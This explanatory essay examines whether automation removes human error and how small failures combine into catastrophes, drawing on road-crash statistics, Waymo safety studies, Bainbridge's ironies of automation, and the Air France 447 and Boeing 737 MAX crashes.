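# Will automation remove human error, and can small failures add up to a catastrophe?

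## What do the two claims say?

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people once did. More and more of that work requires judgement, such as driving, monitoring a power station or reading medical scans. People who discuss the safety of an automated society often make one of two claims. One is that machines will remove human error, and most accidents with it. The other is that many minor technical failures could combine to cause a catastrophe, with no single large cause. Both claims use terms that researchers developed while studying accidents in factories, hospitals, aircraft and nuclear plants.

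### Errors, hazards and safeguards

Human error, in the wide sense, is an action or omission that departs from what the person intended or what the task required. The person may be an operator, who runs or supervises a system while it works, such as a driver, pilot or control-room worker. Designers, maintenance workers and managers also make errors, sometimes years before anything goes wrong.

James Reason, a British psychologist who did much to shape the study of human error, became interested in the subject while making tea one afternoon in the early 1970s. His cat howled to be fed, so he opened a tin of cat food and spooned some into the teapot, according to *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of his memoir-like book *A Life in Error*. This was a slip, in which the plan is sound but the action does not follow it. A lapse is the same sort of failure in memory, such as forgetting a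 step. In a mistake, the action follows the plan but the plan is wrong. Mistakes are harder to notice, partly because people can disagree even afterwards about what the right plan would have been.

A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes most violations as well-meaning shortcuts rather than sabotage, taken by people trying to get a job done, often with poor equipment. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. HSE advises that training helps against mistakes but cannot eliminate slips, which are common among highly practised people. Better design can make slips rarer.

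A single event may contain several types. Reason found both a slip and a violation in the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster. A slip at the start of a test left the reactor running at too low a power. The operators could not raise the power back to the level they wanted, but chose to continue the test, violating the safety procedures.

Reason also excluded luck from his definition of error. A pedestrian struck by falling space debris has made no error, while a golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree onto the green has still hit a bad shot. We therefore can't tell whether somebody erred just from whether there was an accident.

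A hazard is anything that can do harm, such as the heat in a reactor core or a heavy bus at speed. A safeguard stands between the hazard and the people it could hurt. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, counted alarms, automatic shutdowns and written procedures as safeguards, along with people such as surgeons, anaesthetists, pilots and control-room operators. An accident happens when a hazard gets past the safeguards and does damage.

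Some of the faults that let it through are latent failures, which lie unnoticed until other events make them matter. An example is an alarm that an electrician wired wrongly ten years ago and that nobody has needed since. Reason traced such "latent conditions" to decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and added that these decisions need not have been mistakes.

### Automation as the cure for human error

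The Institute for Policy Innovation, a US think tank, makes a typical version of the claim about automation in *AI and Human Error*, a comment published in the week of a fatal accident at New York's LaGuardia Airport. The institute attributes 90 to 95 percent of traffic accidents, 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents and 75 to 96 percent of maritime accidents to human error. It argues that AI "could eliminate most accidents due to human error" because chips and software do not tire or lose concentration, and decide in millionths of a second where a person might need five or ten seconds. Axios noted in *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* that people so often present automation as a life saver because of a similar figure for US road crashes, 94 percent.

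The UK government's wording varies in strength. In June 2025, *Driving innovation* (2025) described the government's pilots of self-driving vehicles as "aiming to reduce human error" and said that such vehicles never get distracted or tired and will not speed or drink-drive. A year later, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) said the technology "could cut out human error altogether". The full text, which Wired-Gov carried under the same title (2026), supports this with the figure that drivers contribute to 88 percent of reported road collisions.

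The claim about automation has at least four versions: that operators will make fewer errors, that there will be no human error at all, that there will be fewer accidents, and that the chance of a catastrophe will fall. Each version can be true while the next is false, as the example of an imaginary town shows, but they are easy to confuse.

Suppose the town replaces the drivers of its 500 buses with an automated system. Operator errors drop to almost nothing because hardly any operators remain. Human error still occurs, such as when a mechanic mounts a camera at the wrong angle or a manager approves a timetable with no time for cleaning the sensors.

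Now suppose that every designer, mechanic and manager works without error. Steel still wears out, and a crack too fine for any inspection to reveal can still break an axle. Drivers used to hear the grinding and pull over. If nothing in the new system does this, broken axles will cause more accidents than before. If they were a large enough part of the total, the town will have more accidents overall, even though nobody has made an error.

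Suppose instead that removing the drivers cuts deaths from separate collisions from ten a year to one. But all 500 buses run the same software, and each year there is a 1 in 500 chance that a faulty update disables the whole fleet's brakes in the rush hour and kills 1,000 people. That adds an average of two deaths a year (1,000 divided by 500), for a total of three, which is still far fewer than ten. Yet the town now has a chance of losing a thousand people in one morning, which it did not have with 500 separate drivers. Two residents could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether the buses had become safer, if one cared about the average and the other about the worst day.

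Many supporters of automation defend only the version about accidents. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, argues that we should ask whether driverless cars are safer than people, not whether they are perfect. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, writes that automated vehicles could save tens of thousands of lives each year. Similarly, the British approval standard requires self-driving vehicles to do better than the average human driver, but does not require them never to fail.

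The AI company Faculty, in *AI Safety* (2019), went further and saw an opportunity to "eliminate most of the sources of human error". But it also acknowledged in the article that errors made by AI generally have a human source, either in the data or in the code. On that view, automation removes the errors of the people who operate a system but leaves some of the errors of the people who build it.

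People spell out the version about catastrophe least often. The Institute for Policy Innovation comes close by listing Chernobyl and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident among events attributed to human error. The implied argument is that if people caused the worst accidents, removing people should make such accidents rarer. Not everyone in the industry promises an end to accidents. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a conference in September 2026 that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology", according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). He wanted AI companies to investigate and learn from accidents as aviation does.

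Deaths can also fall without a fall in errors. On the same day as its release about cutting out human error altogether, the UK government opened a consultation that describes human error as inevitable and deaths and serious injuries as avoidable. The consultation follows an approach that road planners call the safe system, in which roads and vehicles should protect people when somebody makes a mistake. The two documents are compatible, despite seeming to conflict, if the release is about the person who used to drive the vehicle and the consultation is about everyone on the road.

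### Small failures as the cause of large ones

People often make the claim about small failures in reply to fears that a machine will turn on humanity. In March 2015 Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said the realistic dangers of AI were basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyber attacks. In *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, Stauth (2015) quoted him as saying, "The biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work." He wanted engineers to build systems that stay safe even when their AI components make mistakes.

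That remark covers only half of the claim, that ordinary failure is the thing to worry about. The other half, that ordinary failures add up, comes from accident research. The US health agency AHRQ, summarising Reason's work, holds that an individual's isolated error almost never causes a catastrophic safety failure, and that most accidents come from several smaller errors in surroundings that already have serious flaws. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies the idea to AI and to whole societies in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" route to catastrophe, in which an extremely capable AI causes one sudden and overwhelming event, with an "accumulative" route made of smaller disruptions.

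"Adding up" can mean three things, and the imaginary town can suffer all of them.

In a chain, one failure triggers the next. For example, a bus stops at a junction because of a false alarm, the buses behind it block the next junction, a fire engine cannot get through, and a kitchen fire destroys the whole building. Engineers call this a cascade, and they also use the term when each failure only raises the chance of the next. Kasirzadeh describes a version specific to AI, called an error cascade, in which one system produces a faulty output, other systems build on it, and the error grows as it spreads.

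In a coincidence, popularly called a "perfect storm", independent failures happen together. For example, the warning lights at a railway crossing might fail on the same evening as the forward camera of an approaching bus. Neither failure would have caused the other, and on any other evening each would only have needed a repair. In *To Err is Human*, a well-known report on medical safety, Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson (2000) take this view even of events that look like one person's blunder, attributing most of them to several contributing factors that converge.

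If a single power surge had knocked out both the lights and the camera, the two failures would not have been independent. The town would have had a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail at once for one shared reason. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) raises the possibility that essential institutions could fail at the same time if they all depend on the same AI models or infrastructure.

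In an accumulation, damage builds up until a shock breaks the system. The town sells its spare buses, lets the last drivers' licences expire and postpones repairs. These savings do no harm for years. Then a snowstorm of a kind the town used to handle stops all transport for a month. Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that, in the same way, "smaller, lower-severity disruptions" weaken a society's resilience, its ability to absorb trouble, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which the society cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but not in total.

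One way to tell the three apart is to ask what would have happened without one of the failures. If the bus in the chain had not stopped, none of the rest would have followed. If the crossing lights had worked, the camera would still have failed that evening, but there would have been no accident. If the snowstorm had missed the town, the town would have been just as fragile the next morning, and a later storm would probably have had the same effect. Real sequences can mix the forms. In Kasirzadeh's account, the long weakening is an accumulation, but the collapse is a cascade.

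How failures combine is a separate question from how much harm they cause. A chain of failures can end in minor damage, such as a dented bumper. An unrecoverable catastrophe is a disaster after which society cannot regain its former condition or its control over its future, and very few accidents, even terrible ones, come close to that. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that showing AI could cause severe disruption falls far short of showing it could cause a permanent loss. They divide the path to such a loss into steps, including the first failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it and the failure of recovery, and they ask for a separate argument for each.

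### How the claims bear on each other

James Reason distinguished two approaches to accidents. In the person approach, investigators look for the nurse or pilot who erred and try to make that person less fallible through retraining, discipline or another written procedure. In the system approach, they assume that people will err and ask why the safeguards failed. The claim about automation extends the person approach from retraining people to replacing them. The claim about small failures belongs to the system approach.

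In its strongest form, the claim about small failures is that a catastrophe can happen even when no part is faulty. Suppose the town's buses follow a sensible rule to stop whenever they cannot detect the road clearly, and a machine beside the railway crossing sprays water on hot afternoons to keep down the dust. A bus enters the mist and stops on the tracks. Both machines have met their specifications, and better-made copies of either would have done the same. The sociologist Charles Perrow based a theory of accidents on unforeseen interactions, though the accidents he had in mind usually involve several small failures as well.

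The two claims also give the operator different roles. The claim that automation removes human error treats the operator as a source of errors, while Reason's list of safeguards includes the operator, who may notice the grinding axle or the bus on the tracks. Removing the operator removes both the errors and the safeguard. Whether that makes the town safer depends on how many accidents its drivers caused, how many they prevented, and how much of that prevention the machines can take over. Automation can also add a safeguard without replacing the operator, like an emergency brake that acts only when the driver does not.

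The two claims can mostly both be true. Buses without drivers may crash less often, and the town may still be vulnerable to a chain of failures, a coincidence or a slow accumulation of damage. The claim about small failures isn't specific to machines, since Reason developed his account from accidents in systems that people ran. It conflicts with the fourth version of the claim about automation, the one about catastrophe. Someone who expects automation to make the worst outcomes rarer has to account for failures that no operator caused, and for the loss of operators who might have stopped them.

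## Does automation prevent accidents that people would cause?

Driverless taxis now share the streets of several American cities with human drivers, so we can compare their accident records. For years before this was possible, the argument for automation rested mainly on the claim that 94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error.

### Where the 94 percent comes from

The number comes from a survey by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Investigators examined 5,470 crashes between July 2005 and December 2007, a sample representing about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. The survey covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight that brought out an ambulance and left at least one vehicle needing a tow (Mueller, 2022, *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*). It therefore left out minor collisions and all crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when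 a larger share of drivers are drunk or sleepy.

In NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), investigators normally chose one "critical reason" for each crash, meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact. This is often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent, and to the surroundings, such as a slick road, in another 2 percent. In the rest, the reason was unknown. Among the drivers' critical reasons, 41 percent were failures to notice something, 33 percent were bad decisions such as driving too fast, and 11 percent were errors in handling the car. The remainder were sleep and miscellaneous errors.

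The last failure in a chain isn't necessarily the only one that mattered. Suppose a driver on worn tyres takes a bend too fast and crashes, on a road where engineers never put up a warning sign. An investigator would probably choose the driver's speed as the critical reason, but new tyres or a sign might also have prevented the crash. NHTSA warned that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". The investigators also did not inspect the vehicles in detail, so the vehicle faults they recorded were mostly those visible from outside.

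Many people who quoted the number left out the warning. In a note at the end of the Maine legislature's copy of NHTSA's summary, a resident cites the 94 percent, and the 2 percent for mechanical failure, while arguing that vehicle inspections do not make roads safer. NHTSA left out the warning too. Vice reported that the agency, on its web page about automated vehicles, called the 94 percent the "one critical and tragic fact" behind the vehicles' potential to save lives.

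Jennifer Homendy chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. In January 2022 she asked the government to stop using the number because it "relieves everybody else of responsibility", meaning road planners, engineers and regulators, according to TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. In Streetsblog USA's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* she added that self-driving car companies had used the number to suggest that their cars would simply fix the problem. NHTSA removed it from its website within days of her first interview.

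Homendy was right about the misuse, but drivers do contribute to nearly all crashes. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, collected older studies with similar results in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*. In 1979, American researchers judged human error a definite or probable cause of 90 to 93 percent of the crashes they examined, and a 2001 US study found that driver error caused or contributed to 99 percent of crashes. A machine would not necessarily have avoided those crashes, because it can also drive too fast for the conditions or misjudge what a cyclist will do.

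### How many crashes should a machine avoid?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, tried to answer this question using the same survey. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, sorted the drivers' errors into five groups: perceiving, predicting, deciding, handling the vehicle, and incapacitation by drink, illness or sleep. They then assumed that every vehicle drove itself, saw better than people do and was never incapacitated, but otherwise made the same choices as a human driver.

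On those assumptions, automation would prevent only a third of crashes. Errors of perception alone accounted for 23 percent and incapacitated drivers for 10 percent. The other two-thirds often involved several errors at once. Bad decisions played a part in 41 percent of all crashes, poor handling in 23 percent and wrong predictions in 17 percent.

IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) gives the example of an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The system at first failed to identify her correctly. Better cameras would have solved only part of the problem, because even after identifying her, the system failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car and did not take the right evasive action.

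Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of self-driving car companies and advocacy groups, replied the same day, objecting to the assumption that automated cars would speed and break traffic laws because their passengers wanted them to. PAVE (2020) attributed 38 percent of crashes to speeding and illegal manoeuvres, and added this to the 34 percent to get 72 percent.

The two sides used the same data but disagreed about what engineers would build. PAVE had the better case on that point, since a company can program its cars to keep to the speed limit, and Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, says it does. But PAVE's estimate is generous because it counts every crash that involved speeding as avoidable at a legal speed, even if the driver also misjudged a gap. Neither estimate includes crashes that a machine would cause and a person would not, such as when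 a car brakes hard for an ambulance it has falsely detected. Researchers could not measure those until driverless cars had crashes of their own.

### Waymo's record

In July 2026 IIHS published such a study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Crashes of human-driven and automated cars are hard to compare because drivers and companies report them so differently. US drivers don't report roughly half of their crashes to the police, whereas until 2025 companies had to send the government a report even when a car scraped its underside entering a car park. The researchers therefore read the companies' accounts of 736 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no costly sensors and no company name.

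They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these, 64 of them with no human driver on board. Over the same period, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, which makes Waymo's rate 68 percent lower. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be between 60 and 75 percent.

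| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

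The Austin result means very little, because one fewer crash would have brought Waymo's rate there down to about half the human rate. The San Francisco result probably understates the difference, because Waymo drove mainly within the city, where dense streets tend to have higher crash rates, while the human rate also covers Oakland and other places around the bay. The Phoenix result may overstate the difference, because Arizona counts crashes with as little as $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

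Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, though this figure is based on only two such crashes. Waymo's cars also had 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

Understanding AI's article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) found a similar pattern in Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and somebody ran into it from a different direction in another 24. Waymo wrote the reports, so they may favour the company, but a rear-end collision leaves limited room for interpretation.

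When Waymo's cars did contribute to a crash, it was usually by stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that Waymo had not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got past, but the driver of a fifth steered around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. In Arizona, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, something a human driver would be very unlikely to do.

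NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation after a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January. It was drop-off time, and there were other children and double-parked cars around. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, faster than a person could have. That may be true, but a careful person might have been driving more slowly to begin with.

Waymo's own figures now cover more than five times as many miles, a total of 271.3 million without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or a death. By that estimate, its cars had about three of these more serious crashes, and human drivers would have had 58.

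The observed reductions are much closer to PAVE's 72 percent than to the one-third reduction that IIHS expected in 2020. The numbers are not strictly comparable, though, because the IIHS study assumed that every vehicle drove itself, while human drivers still rear-end Waymo's cars. If those other vehicles were automated too, many of the remaining crashes might also disappear.

### How fair is the comparison?

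Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways from the human figures because Waymo's driverless cars did not drive on freeways during the study period. The results therefore do not apply to driving at 65 miles per hour. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit for either group, so the researchers could not correct for the difference.

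The Waymo car was also empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, whereas a human-driven car always has somebody in it who could be hurt. Empty cars lower the injury rate even if the driving is no better. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off in either vehicle fell by 82 percent, the same as injuries, and its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board. This is a good answer for crashes in general but a less complete one for injuries, since having fewer people on board does prevent some injuries.

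The choice of human benchmark matters more than either of these. For injury crashes in San Francisco, IIHS used a human rate of 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they also favour the company. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in the city, and the IIHS figures give about 76 percent. The reduction is large either way, but a difference as small as that between 80 and 90 percent could come from the choice of benchmark.

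Both benchmarks include drivers who are drunk, texting or racing. Comparing robotaxis with the average of all drivers is the right test for a city that wants to know whether they will reduce crashes on its streets. A sober, attentive driver who is considering letting the car drive would want a stricter benchmark, but none exists because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

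Waymo's record also covers only one company, so it doesn't show how safe driverless cars are in general. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies do not publish their driverless miles, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped on top of her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road that month. Uber's programme also ended after the death in Tempe. Waymo has the best documented record and is one of the companies that survived, which is some reason to expect a worse average across all the companies that try.

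### How many miles would it take to compare deaths?

Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet of self-driving cars can go a very long way without one and still be no safer than human drivers. If human drivers have *r* fatal crashes per mile, an equally dangerous fleet has an e^(−*rm*) chance of driving *m* miles without one. That chance falls to 5 percent when *rm* is about 3. A fleet with no fatal crashes therefore needs to drive about 3/*r* miles before we can say with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower than the human one.

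The US has recently had between 1.1 and 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, which gives an answer of 250 to 275 million miles. But that rate counts deaths, and it includes freeways, where driving is safer per mile. The IIHS data are a closer match: in the four urban areas, excluding freeways, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. (A fatal collision between two cars counts as two involvements, which is the right way to count for a comparison with one fleet's vehicles.) At that rate, the answer is about 136 million miles.

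Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied, but this is weak evidence that its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers do. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a one in three chance of having none.

Waymo's record now includes fatal crashes. In January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a 27-year-old man, according to the website Humanoid Liability. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and the impact threw him in front of another car; Understanding AI mentions his death in a footnote. In August 2026 a driver in Dallas hit a pedestrian, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, police told CBS News (*Man dies after being hit by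 car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The Waymo did not start the sequence in any of the three, but they still count because the human benchmark includes everyone involved in a fatal crash, not only those at fault.

The Dallas death is not counted here because the 271.3 million miles end in June and do not include that city. That leaves two fatal crashes, compared with about six expected at the human rate. The simple rule of 3/*r* no longer applies, but by the same reasoning, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes by luck about 6 percent of the time. The result is therefore just short of the usual standard of 95 percent confidence. A third fatal crash would raise the probability of so few by luck to 15 percent. Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to show a difference in deaths.

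Waymo's cars are therefore probably involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, though this is not yet established. The serious injuries make it more likely, since there were three against an expected 58. That gap is far too large to be luck, and whatever prevents serious injuries should usually prevent deaths too. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Schneier cites a 2016 paper, *Driving to safety*, for the view that we will need other measures besides side-by-side comparison. One such measure is simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo was testing its own software, and a simulation includes only the dangers its makers thought of.

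All these calculations treat crashes as separate events. A fleet that runs on the same software can also fail all at once, as the 500 buses with the faulty update did. Waymo's cars stalled across San Francisco during the December 2025 blackout. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI. A low crash rate over hundreds of millions of ordinary miles is of little use for estimating how bad a fleet-wide failure could be.

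### What airliners add

Aviation has used automation for much longer, while keeping pilots in the cockpit. Airbus's yearly *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* divides jets into four generations, largely by what their cockpit systems can do. Jets of the 1950s had dials and simple autopilots, and those of the 1960s had autopilots that handled more of the flight. Jets of the 1980s added screens, along with computers that follow a planned route and show the crew their position on a map. Since the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988, many jets have also had computers that relay the pilot's commands to the wings and can block those that would stall the aircraft.

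The rate of fatal accidents per flight has fallen with each generation of jets. The earliest jets had several per million flights. The two most recent generations have long stayed well below one per million, and the newest has the lowest rate.

Automation can't explain all of the improvement in safety, because other things changed over the same decades. Engines became far more reliable. Airlines began to train co-pilots to challenge a captain who was making a mistake, and regulators required devices that warn of high ground ahead. Older jets also tend to spend their last years with poorer airlines or in countries with weaker supervision, which makes their generation's safety record worse than its technology alone would.

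Comparing generations of jets over the same years removes part of the problem, since old and new jets then share the same airports and air traffic control. Comparing kinds of accident helps more. If computers that prevent stalls made the difference, the newest jets should have a bigger advantage in accidents where the crew loses control of the aircraft than in accidents where it runs off the end of the runway. Airbus reports roughly this pattern. Airbus has a commercial interest in the result because it sells such jets, but better training or stricter regulation would not obviously produce the same pattern, so automation probably accounts for a good part of the reduction in loss-of-control accidents.

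In all four generations, however, two trained pilots flew with the automation. Pilots sometimes lost control of the aircraft after the automation returned control to them, as on Air France 447 in 2009, or had to counteract it, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. On many other flights, the crew dealt with a fault and landed, but those flights aren't in a table of fatal accidents. The aviation record is good evidence for giving pilots better machines, but it doesn't show how safe the same jets would be without pilots, because no airline has flown them that way.

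## Where does human error remain once the operator is gone?

Airlines kept their pilots, but chemical plants and power stations began moving people away from the controls decades ago. By the early 1980s, computers ran many of these plants in normal conditions while the operators mostly watched. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined the work that remained for those operators. People still cite her five-page paper when they argue that automation moves human error to new places without removing it.

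### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers who think operators are unreliable will try to remove them from the system, but engineers also make mistakes, and Bainbridge considered those mistakes a major source of operating problems. She could not say how many problems they caused. People who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them, partly because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others and people disagree about where an error began. USENIX's *ACME*, a slide for software engineers, makes the related point that automation turns some operator errors into design errors, which are harder to detect and fix.

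Designers also leave the operator with whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection". In the plants she studied, these tasks were usually to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

Taking over from a machine requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Somebody who has spent years watching the machine may have become a beginner again, and may be unable to tell whether the process is swinging because of a fault or because of his own corrections. He also usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

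Knowledge fades in the same way. Bainbridge compared it to a school subject you once passed an exam in and have not thought about since. She reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Even experts need time to get a feel for what the process is doing, and they do not have that time in an emergency. Operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift for this purpose.

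People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. One traditional remedy was to make operators log the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

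Even an attentive operator can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because engineers install the computer to decide faster than a person and take more into account. Automatic control may also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a brake on one of the imaginary town's buses begins to drag and pulls the bus to the left. The software steers slightly to the right, then a little more each day, and nobody feels the pull until the steering reaches its limit.

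Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator. But trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that happen too fast for a person to handle. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

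Much of this argument depends on somebody having to take over. A taxi with no driver on board has to handle problems itself or stop, and Waymo's low crash rates suggest that this can work well on city streets. Its designers, mechanics and managers can still make mistakes, but no bored driver has to take the wheel suddenly. Stopping is not always possible, however, as in Bainbridge's own example of an aircraft in flight.

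### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. France's accident investigators, the BEA, used the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next. Search teams recovered the recorders from the bottom of the Atlantic almost two years later.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot switched off after the computers detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the normal protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

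One co-pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound and continued for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The co-pilot at the controls selected full power and kept pulling up.

When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had switched off, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet per minute. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, but only because the measured speed had become so low that the computers rejected the data they needed to detect a stall. When the pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the data became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone on board died. BEA concluded that "the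 crew never understood that they were stalling".

The original fault was small. The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, and the engines and control surfaces worked throughout. Crews on other flights had lost their speed readings in the same way and kept control. But these two co-pilots had never been trained, in flight at high altitude, to fly by hand or to follow the procedure for unreliable speed readings. They had less than a minute before the aircraft left the range in which it could fly normally.

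Other people had made mistakes long before that night. Aviation specialists knew that ice could block the probes but misunderstood the danger. The European regulator had reviewed earlier cases and decided not to require new probes. Air France was replacing its probes anyway, and had modified its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before Flight 447 took off. The cockpit displays also had no clear message that the speed readings disagreed.

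The BEA also criticised the safety planning for assuming that a crew would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. These steps are not independent safeguards, because both rely on the same two people understanding what is happening. Once the pilots had lost control of the flight path, they had little chance of diagnosing the fault.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

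In the 737 MAX crashes, the pilots had to fight the automation. New software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without any input from them. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that in both crashes the failure of a single sensor triggered MCAS. The sensor measures the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

The first crash was Lion Air Flight 610, which hit the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. The two crashes killed 346 people.

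In *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), Indonesia's investigators, KNKT, traced the Lion Air crash to the actions of several groups of people. Maintenance workers installed a faulty sensor before the aircraft's previous flight. The crew of that flight had similar trouble but recorded the defect incompletely, and nobody fixed it. Boeing's engineers had designed MCAS to take data from that sensor alone, and the pilots had no information about the system.

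The engineers also assumed, following guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, that a crew would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* notes that the Lion Air pilots took longer, and that MCAS activated repeatedly, a scenario Boeing had not examined. Most people would need more than three seconds to understand why an aircraft kept diving by itself, especially if they had never heard of the software responsible.

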